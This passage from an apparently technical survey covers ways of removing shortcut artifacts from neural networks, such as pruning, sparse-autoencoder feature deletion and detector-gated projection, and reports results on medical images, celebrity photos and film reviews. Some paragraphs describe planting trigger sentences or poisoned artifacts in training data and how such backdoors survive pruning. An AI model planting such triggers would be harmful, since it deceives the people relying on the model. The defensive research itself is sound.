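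where E is the average over the trusted data and λ sets the strength. With λ = 1, a unit with an average squared activation of 9 keeps 90% of its signal, and a unit that is never active on clean data drops to zero.

Units that detect rare core features also look idle. Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 when a photograph shows a blue-whitish veil and 0 otherwise, and 1% of the clean photographs show a veil. Its average squared activation is 0.09, so it keeps only 8% of its signal. In the experiments, pruning with a small sample usually reduced clean accuracy for this reason.

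The formula also fails when the artifact shares units with core features. Linhardt and colleagues therefore developed a second version that prunes directions instead of units. It applies the same scaling along the principal components of the clean activations, the directions in which those activations vary most.

They compared pruning by unit with pruning by principal component on handwritten digits with four kinds of artifact. Pruning by unit worked for a three-pixel mark in the corner but lowered accuracy when the artifact was blur, a colour shift or a missing lower part of the digit. Pruning by principal component kept accuracy high in all four cases. To see why, they measured how concentrated each artifact's effect was by dividing the length of the change in activations by the sum of its absolute entries. The result is 1 if a single unit changes and 1/√k if *k* units change equally. The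 effects of the corner mark and the missing part were more concentrated than those of blur or colour, but pruning by unit worked only for the mark.

In a test on text, they trained a language model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, after appending "But that's just my unrefined opinion." to a quarter of the positive training reviews. They then pruned it by principal component, using 2,000 reviews without the sentence.

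| Model | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Accuracy with the sentence added to every review |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.4% | 50% |
| Pruned | 90.1% | 88.8% |

Pruning cost 2.3 points of clean accuracy and recovered 38.8 points under the artifact.

The gains were smaller on photographs. For skin lesions with coloured patches, pruning by principal component preserved accuracy on clean images and was the only method to raise accuracy on images with patches by more than ten points. The model still depended somewhat on the patches. Fine-tuning the whole network on clean images improved accuracy on clean images but barely changed it on images with patches. For mountain bikes, where the artifact was a grey frame, no method beat the original model, even on framed images. The frame had little effect on the original model, so the damage from the correction outweighed the benefit.

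Linhardt and colleagues also pruned a network that recognises blond hair in celebrity photographs. The original network had treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair. Pruning weakened this shortcut and raised recall (the share of blond people the network finds) among men and people wearing neckties. Recall fell for blurry photographs and people in hats. They explain that the hair is hard to see in these photographs, so the original network had probably used weak cues such as make-up.

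This kind of pruning can fail to remove a planted artifact. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) added artifacts to training data without changing any labels, in networks whose units communicate by pulses. The researchers deleted the units least active on clean data until clean accuracy had fallen by four points. The artifact's success rate did not change in three settings, and the largest drops elsewhere (0.25 and 0.28) were within about two standard errors of zero. The networks had learned the artifact with neurons that clean inputs also activate, so there were no idle units to delete.

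### Finer units from sparse autoencoders

If the trouble is that one neuron does several jobs, a developer can try to split the jobs up first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a sum of many features, of which only a few are active for a given input. Each feature *i* has an activation fᵢ and a direction dᵢ. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives the usual way to delete a set *S* of them:

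ã = a − Σ_{i∈S} fᵢ dᵢ

Unlike P-ClArC, this edit does not change an input if none of the deleted features is active, so deleting a feature that responds only to rulers would not affect photographs without rulers.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, compared deleting such features with deleting neurons. CLIP classifies an image by matching it to text descriptions, and they expanded its 768 activations per layer into 49,152 features. The tasks were classifying celebrities by gender, with blond hair as the spurious feature, and telling waterbirds from landbirds, with the background as the spurious feature. They selected neurons or features by their difference in average activation and tuned the cut-off on validation data. Under a strict rule, they maximized both overall and worst-group accuracy. Under a relaxed rule, they prioritized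 the worst group and allowed the other groups to lose up to 4%. The table shows the layer with the best worst-group accuracy for each method.

| What they deleted | Celebrities, overall | Celebrities, worst group | Birds, overall | Birds, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.8% | 77.8% | 68.8% | 22.4% |
| Neurons, strict | 92.8% | 78.9% | 68.8% | 22.4% |
| Autoencoder features, strict | 93.6% | 81.1% | 69.0% | 24.6% |
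| Neurons, relaxed | 93.5% | 80.6% | 68.8% | 22.4% |
| Autoencoder features, relaxed | 94.7% | 86.7% | 70.1% | 36.6% |
| Random features, relaxed | 92.9% | 78.9% | 68.8% | 22.6% |

Deleting autoencoder features helped the worst group more than deleting neurons did in both tasks, and overall accuracy did not fall. The strict gains are small. The worst-group figures for celebrities are all consistent with a group of 180 photographs, so the rise from 77.8% to 81.1% means six more correctly classified photographs. The relaxed gain is 16 photographs, far more than random deletion achieved. The comparison also favoured the features, because Joseph and colleagues tried up to five autoencoders per layer but only one set of neurons.

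A further test used images with misleading text, such as the word "tiger" written across a photograph of something else. Deleting 495 of the 49,152 features raised accuracy on three collections of such images from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 0.7 percentage points. The same test was not reported for neurons.

### Whether finer features reduce the loss

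The comparison by Joseph and colleagues shows that deleting finer features can remove more of a shortcut than deleting neurons, without lowering overall accuracy. It doesn't show that deleting features does less damage, because deleting neurons also lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points at worst under the strict rule. The tuning rejected any set of neurons that did harm, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy would have fallen if the researchers had deleted enough neurons to remove the shortcut. A fair test would delete neurons or features until the artifact had the same small effect in both cases, then compare clean accuracy.

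A common benchmark score does not answer the question either. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes it as comparing three classifiers on balanced data: the biased one, the same one after feature deletion, and a reference trained on balanced data. The score is the share of the accuracy gap between the biased classifier and the reference that deletion closes. If the three accuracies are 60%, 75% and 90%, the score is 0.5. Deletion could produce this score by removing half the shortcut without damage, or by removing all of it and damaging core features.

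Autoencoder features can also serve several functions. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) found features in language models that recur across distinct tasks. Deleting nine features cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while deleting random features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Deleting a shared feature to fix one task could therefore reduce accuracy on another.

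The opposite problem is that an autoencoder may split an artifact over many features. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained an autoencoder on a chest X-ray model. A language model judged that 24 of the 120 features that best separated collapsed lungs from other images marked tubes or drains. They used these features to find directions for a training penalty against the drain shortcut, and a span of eight directions worked better than one. They suggest that drains vary in side, course and position, or that the features also picked up other cues. Deleting one drain feature would probably leave most of the shortcut in place. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight selected features in an aircraft classifier, one at a time, and no prediction changed.

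The list of features to delete is also specific to one autoencoder. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) points out that a second autoencoder, trained from a different random start, may split one feature into several. The paper tests replacements of up to eight features. A developer who retrains the autoencoder has to select and test the features again.

### How many units to delete

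*Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025) measured how damage to accuracy varied with the number of neurons edited. The shortcut was a language model's memory of test questions that had leaked into its training data. The researchers ranked neurons by their role in this shortcut and overwrote the activations of the highest-ranked ones. They did the same to a clean model that had never seen the questions, so any accuracy it lost was a side effect of the edit. With 5,000 neurons overwritten, about 1.4% of the total in one model, the contaminated model's accuracy had fallen to roughly the clean model's level, and the clean model's accuracy had barely changed. With 20,000 overwritten, both models were losing accuracy.

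*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) changes individual weights instead of deleting units. When the edits were too strong, worst-group accuracy fell again, because a different group that relied more on the removed feature became the worst-performing one.

Without images of the artifact, a developer can use only clean accuracy to decide how strongly to prune. Linhardt and colleagues suggest the strongest pruning that lowers clean accuracy by at most 1% to 5%, but the best limit varied between tasks. On the digits with the corner mark, a 5% limit lowered accuracy by about four points, while a limit of zero would have removed the shortcut with no loss. With artifact images, the developer can delete units in order of rank, plot clean accuracy for each class alongside the gap between paired images, and stop when further deletions lower accuracy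 without narrowing the gap.

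## Applying the correction only when an artifact is detected

Every edit described so far acts on all inputs, including those without the artifact. If few photographs contain a ruler, most of the accuracy loss from a projection occurs on photographs that needed no correction. Reactive ClArC, a variant of P-ClArC that Bareeva and colleagues proposed in 2024, checks each input first and edits only some of them.

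### Two passes through the head

The procedure has three steps:

1. The network processes the photograph as usual, which gives the activations at the chosen layer and a first prediction.
2. A condition selects which of the known artifacts to remove, possibly none.
3. If the condition selects none, the first prediction stands. Otherwise the projection removes the selected artifacts' directions, and the head makes a second prediction from the edited activations.

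The earlier layers run only once, so the extra computing cost is small. With several artifacts, the edit is

a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z)

where *V* has one column for the direction of each selected artifact and *z* is the average over images that contain none of them. The factor (VᵀV)⁻¹ stops the edit from subtracting twice what two overlapping directions share.

Bareeva and colleagues tested three conditions for applying the correction. A class gate applies it when the model's first prediction is a class associated with the artifact. A detector gate applies it when a linear classifier finds the artifact in the activations. A combined gate requires both. They also suggested, but did not test, correcting only when an explanation method shows that the artifact influenced the prediction, or when an expert asks for a correction.

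The two-activation network from the first section, which predicts melanoma when its activations sum to more than 3, shows what each gate protects. Suppose the detector makes no mistakes, but the developer has estimated the ruler direction as (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1).

| Photograph | Original score | Ungated projection | Class gate (acts on "melanoma") | Detector gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole, no ruler (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
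| Mole with ruler (1, 4) | 5 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Melanoma, no ruler (5, 0) | 5 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 5 |
| Melanoma with ruler (5, 4) | 9 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

All three corrections fix the model's error on the mole photographed with a ruler. The model still classifies the melanoma without a ruler correctly only if the correction is applied just when a detector finds a ruler, and it misclassifies the melanoma with a ruler under all three corrections.

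The class gate loses both melanomas because it acts only on "melanoma" predictions. It can't recover a melanoma that the first pass missed, and it can lose one that the first pass caught. The gated model catches a melanoma only if both passes do, so it can never catch more melanomas than either the original model or the ungated correction. By the same argument, it clears at least as many moles as either of them, so a class gate favors the classes that the artifact doesn't point to over the one it does.

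### The cost of false alarms

A detector gate changes a clean image only when the detector raises a false alarm, so

clean loss = false-alarm rate × accuracy lost on the falsely flagged images

On skin photographs, applying the projection to every image lowered ResNet18's clean accuracy from 83.3% to 61.0%, a drop of 22.3 points. If a detector flagged 10% of the clean images and those images were typical, correcting only the flagged images would lower accuracy by a tenth of that, or about 2.2 points.

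This estimate is optimistic because a detector wrongly flags the clean images that most resemble the artifact. These tend to lie furthest along the artifact direction, so the projection moves them most. Suppose clean images are normally distributed along *v* and the detector flags the 10% that lie furthest towards the artifact. On average, these lie 1.75 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.8 for a typical clean image. If the projection lowered accuracy on them by 50 points, accuracy on all clean images would fall by 5 points. In the worst case, the projection would make the model wrong on every flagged image, and clean accuracy would fall by 8.3 points if the original model was right on 83.3% of them.

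With a linear head, the correction in this example shifts the score of every falsely flagged image in the same direction. If rulers raise the melanoma score, the correction lowers it, so false alarms can cause missed melanomas but not unnecessary biopsies. Developers should therefore measure the accuracy loss for each class.

A test on text shows how much it matters which inputs are corrected. In *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models*, Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell from a biography whether a person is a nurse or a surgeon. They used LEACE to remove gender from the activations for only some of the biographies. Their score combines accuracy with how equally the classifier recognises each profession among men and women.

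| Share of biographies corrected | Chosen at random | Chosen because the edit changes the prediction most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| 5% | 92.9 | 93.3 |
| 10% | 92.0 | 90.3 |
| 15% | 91.1 | 86.3 |
| All | 72.8 | 72.8 |

Correcting the 15% of inputs that the edit changed most lowered the score by 7.2 points, three times the drop from correcting a random 15%. The edit helped, however, when the task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones and the edit removed the writer's dialect. Applying it to every tweet raised the score from 70.7 to 76.5, and applying it only to the 15% it changed most raised the score to 79.8. Choosing the inputs that the edit changes most therefore magnifies its effect, whether good or bad.

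Kuzmin and colleagues found that correcting all the biographies lowered accuracy from 96.7% to 60.5%. When they corrected only a small share, whose size they set on validation data, accuracy was 92.0% if they chose the most changed predictions and 94.6% if they chose the least confident ones. Selective editing can therefore avoid a very large loss, but the experiment is only indirect evidence about detectors because they did not choose which predictions to correct by looking for an artifact.

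### Rare artifacts and imperfect detectors

When the artifact is rare, most of the detector's alarms can be false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 photographs contain a ruler, and the detector flags 18 of them along with 98 of the 980 clean ones. Then 16% of the flagged photographs contain a ruler. If the correction raises accuracy by 30 points on those and lowers it by 22.3 points on the falsely flagged ones, it adds about 5 correct predictions and loses about 22. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to below 2.5% for the correction to raise overall accuracy. A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector will then miss more rulers.

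Checking for more artifacts increases the share of clean images that are corrected unnecessarily. If ten detectors each flag 10% of clean images independently, about 65% of clean images trigger at least one.

Pahde and colleagues measured how well linear directions rank images with an artifact above images without it. For rulers and band-aids on skin, the AUC was between 0.97 and 1.00 at every layer they tested. For pacemakers in VGG16, it ranged from 0.70 at an early layer to 0.98 at a later one, so the best layer for detection has to be found by testing. A detector with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms. For timestamps on gut images, the last convolutional layer of VGG16 gave an AUC of 0.98 but an average precision of only 0.43. Average precision falls when many clean images rank above some of the artifact images.

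Some apparent false alarms are labelling errors. Pahde and colleagues found unlabelled artifacts in some of the supposedly clean images that ranked highest for rulers and pacemakers. Looking at the flagged images before counting them as mistakes can catch these errors.

### Results on skin photographs

Bareeva and colleagues compared the gates on ISIC2019 with three networks and three artifacts: band-aids, skin markers and light reflections. They tested each model on clean photographs, on photographs that contain a real artifact, and on photographs into which they had pasted a reflection. The accuracies for real artifacts are all consistent with a set of only 56 photographs.

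| Network | Correction | Clean | Real artifacts | Pasted reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | None | 83.3% | 80.4% | 50.1% |
| | Ungated | 61.0% | 80.4% | 45.1% |
| | Class gate | 83.3% | 80.4% | 59.5% |
| | Detector gate | 83.0% | 82.1% | 46.2% |
| | Combined gate | 83.0% | 80.4% | 50.3% |
| VGG16 | None | 79.5% | 78.6% | 20.1% |
| | Ungated | 63.8% | 76.8% | 56.8% |
| | Class gate | 78.2% | 78.6% | 47.7% |
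| | Detector gate | 79.2% | 82.1% | 27.6% |
| | Combined gate | 79.2% | 83.9% | 27.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 85.3% | 83.9% | 57.9% |
| | Ungated | 51.5% | 60.7% | 51.7% |
| | Class gate | 78.6% | 58.9% | 65.7% |
| | Detector gate | 83.5% | 60.7% | 59.8% |
| | Combined gate | 84.4% | 58.9% | 63.0% |

Gating recovered nearly all of the clean accuracy. With the detector gate, accuracy fell by 0.3 points in ResNet18 and VGG16 and by 1.8 points in EfficientNet, compared with 16 to 34 points without gating. The ResNet18 loss is well below the 2.2 points estimated above, so either the detectors flagged far fewer than 10% of clean images or the correction did little harm to accuracy on the images they flagged. Bareeva and colleagues report the detectors' accuracy on held-out images, 95.9% to 100% for ResNet18, but not their false-alarm rates. They also show a few clean images that the combined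 gate left uncorrected even though they lie far along an artifact direction.

The ungated projection did more damage than its accuracy suggests. EfficientNet's F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class, fell from 82.0% to 8.5% when averaged over the eight classes. A model that called every photograph an ordinary mole, the most common class, would also average 8.5% if moles made up 51.5% of the images. The projection apparently made the network give the same answer for nearly every photograph.

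Gating made the correction much less effective on the images it was meant to help. In VGG16, the ungated projection raised accuracy on pasted reflections from 20.1% to 56.8%, while the detector gate raised it only to 27.6% and the combined gate to 27.4%. If the detected images are typical, the detector found the reflection in about a fifth of the photographs, although it had been 93.4% accurate on held-out images. Bareeva and colleagues also attribute the result to conditions that fail to trigger the correction. In ResNet18, the detector gate did slightly worse on pasted reflections than no correction.

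The class gate corrects for reflections when the network predicts benign keratosis, the harmless growth that reflections accompany in the training data, so it doesn't need to detect the reflection. It did better on these images than the detector gate in all three networks. In VGG16 it was less accurate than the ungated projection (47.7% against 56.8%), but its average F1 score was higher (32.1% against 24.3%), so it performed more evenly across the classes.

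### Results on synthetic birds

In the two-species bird data described earlier, the network learns to predict the second species whenever an image contains a green box. In the test set, boxes appear only beside birds of the first species.

| Network | Correction | Clean birds | Birds with a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | None | 98.8% | 12.1% |
| | Ungated | 40.1% | 100% |
| | Class gate | 40.1% | 100% |
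| | Detector gate | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| VGG16 | None | 98.8% | 27.3% |
| | Ungated | 59.9% | 0% |
| | Class gate | 98.8% | 27.3% |
| | Detector gate | 95.2% | 3.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 99.4% | 6.1% |
| | Ungated | 91.6% | 3.0% |
| | Class gate | 99.4% | 6.1% |
| | Detector gate | 99.4% | 3.0% |

The ungated results for ResNet18 and VGG16 are consistent with each model calling every bird the same species. The test set has 100 birds of each species, and the accuracies on boxed birds are all consistent with there being 33 of them. That leaves 167 clean birds, 67 of the first species and 100 of the second. A model that calls every bird the first species would get 67 of the 167 clean birds right, or 40.1%, and all of the boxed ones, as ResNet18 did. A model that calls every bird the second species would score 59.9% on clean birds and 0% on boxed ones, as VGG16 did.

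This also explains the results of the class gate, which applies the correction only when the model first predicts the second species. In ResNet18, the projection changed all of those predictions to the first species, so the gate preserved none of them. In VGG16, the projection changed none of them, so the gated model made the same predictions as the uncorrected one. The combined gate gave the same accuracies as the class gate in VGG16 and EfficientNet, and as the detector gate in ResNet18.

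The detector gate succeeded only in ResNet18, where it caused two clean bird images to be misclassified and corrected 28 boxed ones. The detector must have missed the one boxed image that was still misclassified, since the projection would have corrected it. The gate failed in the other two networks because the projection itself did not work there.

Bareeva and colleagues also tested gating on their bird data with ten species and ten artifacts, where the ungated projection reduced clean accuracy to between 3.6% and 10.7%. With the combined gate, clean accuracy matched the uncorrected model's for ResNet18 (93.3%) and VGG16 (91.8%) and fell from 86.6% to 83.4% for EfficientNet.

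### Results with artifacts inserted by computer

In a second set of experiments, from 2025, Pahde and colleagues planted one artifact in the training data of each of three medical tasks: a black border on skin lesions, a timestamp on photographs of the gut, and extra brightness on chest X-rays. Each artifact appeared only in images with one diagnosis. They tested the networks on clean images and on images that all contained the artifact. Their gate used each artifact's direction to detect it, and applied the correction only to images where it was detected.

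| Network | Images | Clean: none | Clean: ungated | Clean: gated | Artifact: none | Artifact: ungated | Artifact: gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Skin | 87% | 82% | 87% | 28% | 59% | 60% |
| | Gut | 97% | 83% | 97% | 62% | 92% | 92% |
| | Chest | 81% | 72% | 81% | 44% | 76% | 76% |
| VGG16 | Skin | 85% | 42% | 84% | 25% | 58% | 59% |
| | Gut | 97% | 78% | 97% | 67% | 88% | 89% |
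| | Chest | 83% | 77% | 83% | 53% | 78% | 78% |
| Vision transformer | Skin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 27% | 30% | 30% |
| | Gut | 93% | 93% | 93% | 42% | 43% | 42% |
| | Chest | 80% | 80% | 80% | 25% | 32% | 32% |

In ResNet50 and VGG16, the gate avoided nearly all of the accuracy loss on clean images and kept the full benefit on images with the artifact. The conditions were favourable because a computer had inserted the same kind of artifact in every affected image, which made detection easy. Real artifacts are harder to detect, since rulers vary more and a reflection can look like pale skin.

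The gate did not help in the vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, because the projection barely changed the model. It neither hurt performance on clean images nor removed much of the shortcut. The gate was also unnecessary for recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Pahde and colleagues added noise to half of the training recordings that showed a thickened heart muscle. The ungated projection cut false diagnoses of this condition on noisy recordings from 43% to 2%, while accuracy on clean recordings stayed at 96%.

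### Tests by other groups

Both sets of experiments come from the research group that developed the method, at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin. Delzer and Bender left the gated version out of their independent comparison because it was too recent.

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) proposes a different way to edit a model and tests P-ClArC as a baseline, but only without a gate. The researchers attached a pattern to some training images of one class. On clean test images of that class, P-ClArC lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 16.9% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and from 81.3% to 8.3% on ImageNet, a larger collection. By the argument given for melanomas, a gate that acted whenever the network predicted this class could not have done better than 16.9% and 8.3% on these images. A good artifact detector might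 have prevented most of the loss.

The most thorough independent test of detector-triggered repair concerns recorded signals rather than a model's activations. Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact removal improves electrodermal waveforms but not downstream classification*, studied skin conductance, which rises with sweating and is easily disturbed by movement. They trained a network on 33 recordings that experts had cleaned and held out 10 more for testing. For each moment, the network estimates the probability *p* of an artifact and a correction *r*, and adds *p* × *r* to the signal. They then applied the frozen network to recordings of 11 people whose balance was disturbed in virtual reality. Five published classifiers predicted whether each 12-second stretch came before or after a disturbance.

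The detector was good, with a median AUC of 0.94 on the expert-cleaned recordings, and the repair reduced the error within artifacts by 17.8%. But no classifier improved. Changes in accuracy ranged from −1.35 to +0.93 points, and two of the five classifiers lost accuracy by a statistically significant margin. On average, 92.8% of predictions stayed the same, 3.5% changed from wrong to right and 3.7% from right to wrong.

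Much of the problem was that the gate acted when no correction was needed. On the expert-cleaned recordings, its average artifact probability was about three times the true share of artifacts. In 57.4% of the stretches, a perfect repair would not have changed the features that one of the classifiers uses, but the gate changed them in every one of those stretches. A stricter yes/no gate altered 25.0% of the signal instead of 99.8%, but it did not reduce waveform error further or better preserve the body's genuine responses.

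There was also little to gain. The researchers estimated that artifacts made up only about 4.6% of the virtual-reality recordings. When they deliberately added artifacts and repaired exactly those places, one classifier regained 3.3 points and another gained nothing. With the learned gate, the first classifier regained 1.2 points, but the margin of error included zero.

This study differs from projection because its classifiers were trained separately on raw and repaired signals, and nothing suggests that they had used the artifacts as shortcuts. It still shows that an accurate detector and a visibly cleaner input do not guarantee better decisions.

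Chai and colleagues also found that accuracy was 11.3 points lower on the recordings with more apparent artifacts. Within individual participants, the difference was 0.1 points, because a few people who were hard to classify also had most of the artifacts. The larger gap therefore may not justify cleaning the recordings. Similarly, accuracy could be lower on photographs with rulers because doctors measure the lesions that are hardest to diagnose.

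### Damage to images that contain the artifact

Gating does not protect core features in the images it corrects. The uncorrected EfficientNet correctly classified 83.9% of the skin photographs with real artifacts. The detector gate lowered this to 60.7%, the same accuracy and average F1 score as the ungated projection. The network with the ungated projection classified nearly every clean photograph as a mole, so it probably did the same with these. The gated network would then classify a melanoma beside a band-aid as harmless, however well the detector worked.

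This barely shows in clean accuracy, which is 83.5% against the original 85.3%. It would also barely show in overall accuracy on a collection where few photographs contain artifacts. Developers should therefore test the ungated projection on images with the artifact, separately for each class, before adding a gate. If it does badly there, they need a better projection. Bareeva and colleagues note that a gate can also control other edits, such as LEACE, but they tested it only with P-ClArC.

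### Artifacts that the detector misses

When the detector misses an artifact, the original model classifies the image with its shortcut intact. If the detector finds 80% of rulers, and accuracy on ruler photographs is 50% before correction and 80% after it, the gated model classifies 74% of those photographs correctly.

That figure could be too low or too high. A detector tends to miss rulers that are faint or partly out of frame, and these may also influence the head less. But the detector and the head can respond to different signs of the same artifact. VGG16's accuracy on pasted reflections was 20.1%, so the reflections strongly affected its predictions. Yet its detector seems to have missed most of them. The safest test is to measure the gated model's accuracy on images where the artifact conflicts with the class and comes from a hospital or device absent from the detector's training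 data.

### The detector as part of the decision

A gated model can change its diagnosis abruptly when the detector's output crosses the threshold. Suppose the developer of the two-activation network removes the correct direction, (0, 1), whenever the ruler activation exceeds 2. A mole with a border activation of 1.5 and a ruler activation of 1.9 scores 3.4, so the model predicts melanoma. If the ruler is slightly more visible and its activation is 2.1, the correction lowers the score to 1.5 and the model predicts benign.

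Scaling the correction by the detector's estimated probability of an artifact would make the change gradual. *GAPS* (2026) describes two methods researchers use to steer language models, one that switches the steering on or off and one that scales it with the output of a trained classifier. But a gradual gate also makes small changes to many inputs that need none, as the skin-conductance gate did.

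The detector can bring back a bias that the correction was meant to remove. If the detector learned from data in which most rulers accompany melanomas, it may respond partly to the lesion, as explained in the section on overlap. It would then flag melanomas more often than moles in ruler-free photographs, and each false alarm would lower the lesion's melanoma score. A similar risk arises if the detector mistakes pale skin for a reflection, because the gate would then concentrate the damage on patients with pale skin.

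Training the detector on equal numbers of images from each class reduces the first problem. The false-alarm rate still needs to be measured separately for each class and for patient groups whose images might resemble the artifact, and again whenever the clinic changes its cameras or rulers. The test on paired images with and without a ruler should cover the whole gated model and include partly visible rulers, because the detector's output is most likely to change on those images.

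## Comparing projection with other ways to correct the model

A gate protects clean images, but it doesn't help when the projection fails on the images it is applied to. The main alternatives retrain part of the model instead of only editing its activations. They usually take more computation and sometimes more labels, so a developer needs to know how much accuracy they preserve.

### Four alternatives to projection

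The closest relative of projection is a penalty during fine-tuning. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, introduced Right Reason ClArC, or RR-ClArC, which adds this term to the usual training loss:

λ (g·v)²

Here *v* is the artifact direction, *g* lists how much the model's score changes per unit change in each activation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when moving the activations along *v* leaves the score unchanged. With a linear head, *g* is the weight vector *w*, so the penalty pushes w·v towards zero.

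If the developer retrains only a linear head, a very strong penalty is equivalent to projecting and then refitting. A head with weights *w* fitted after the projection scores inputs as if it had weights w − (w·v)v on the unedited activations, and these are exactly the weights at right angles to *v* that a very strong penalty allows. At moderate strengths, unlike projection, the penalty lets the head keep some weight along *v* if core features lie there. The developer can also switch the penalty off for chosen classes, so a classifier could unlearn stripes for horses and keep them for zebras. In experiments by Dreyer and colleagues, RR-ClArC gave the best balance between accuracy on clean images and on images with the artifact, though they still expected some loss of clean accuracy where features overlap.

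Deep Feature Reweighting refits a network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, preferably images the network has not trained on. The method assumes that the network has learned the core features and that the only problem is that the last layer gives the artifact too much weight.

Ordinary training minimizes the average error, which large groups dominate. Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Group DRO), a form of group reweighting, instead minimizes a weighted sum of the groups' errors, raising the weight of groups with a high error. It needs a strong limit on the size of the network's parameters, because the network can otherwise memorize the rare images and keep relying on the spurious feature.

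Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation trains the model on altered images. A generator changes each photograph just enough to flip the model's prediction, and a teacher, ideally a human expert, judges whether the true class has changed. If the generator only added a ruler to a mole and the model now predicts melanoma, the teacher still labels it a mole, and the method adds the altered photograph to the training set with that label. These photographs add examples to the rare groups. The method works even if the artifact and the class coincide in every original image.

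Delzer and Bender compared all four with P-ClArC. They did not test robust self-training, which needs a large set of unlabelled images.

| Method | Artifact labels needed for training | Computing time in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, then refitting | Some images of one class | Seconds for the direction, usually one to two minutes for refitting |
| Penalty (RR-ClArC) | Some images of one class | Sometimes over 200 passes through the data, each 10% to 100% slower than normal |
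| Last-layer refit | A balanced set from all groups | A few passes |
| Group reweighting | Every training image | Several hundred to over 1,000 passes, but under two hours |
| Counterfactual images | None, but a generator and a teacher | The longest, with four generated images per photograph |

### A comparison with very little data

Delzer and Bender used five data sets and aimed for conditions like those in medicine, where data are scarce and the rare groups may contain only a few images.

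| Data set | Task | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Tell whether a small square is dark or bright | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Tell whether a celebrity is smiling | Opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Tell whether a celebrity has blond hair | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Find breast-cancer metastases in microscope images | Colour cast of the hospital's images |
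| Follicles | Tell whether an ovarian follicle is dormant ("primordial") or growing | Size of the follicle |

They made two versions of each of the first four datasets, with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matches the class in 98% of the images of both classes. In the asymmetric version, this is true of only one class, and the other is split evenly. The conflicting 2% of a class therefore amounts to eight training images and two validation images. The test sets are much larger, with 1,600 to 19,400 images divided equally between the groups for Squares, Smiling and Camelyon17.

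Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet18 per version from scratch and applied every correction to that same network. They always fine-tuned the later layers after a projection, so their results do not apply to a frozen model. For the counterfactual method, they used a network trained on balanced data in place of the human teacher, which gave the method information that the other methods lacked. In practice, an expert would have to judge about 4,000 altered images for each 1,000-image set.

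### Results with true labels

Each cell gives the average accuracy over the four groups, followed by the accuracy of the worst group, in percent.

| Data set | Uncorrected | Last-layer refit | Group reweighting | Projection | Penalty | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
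| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
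| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

Projection raised average accuracy in all nine cases. It helped most on Squares (by 27.5 and 17.1 points), symmetric Camelyon17 (16.8) and symmetric Smiling (14.6). On Blond it barely raised the average, and in the symmetric version only one more of the worst group's 165 photographs was classified correctly.

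Across the nine cases, the average gain was 19.4 points for counterfactual images, 14.3 for the penalty, 10.6 for projection, 6.6 for group reweighting and 4.2 for the last-layer refit. Projection was no better than group reweighting on worst-group accuracy, with both averaging about 48%. In four of the nine cases, the projected model's accuracy was still below 50% on at least one group.

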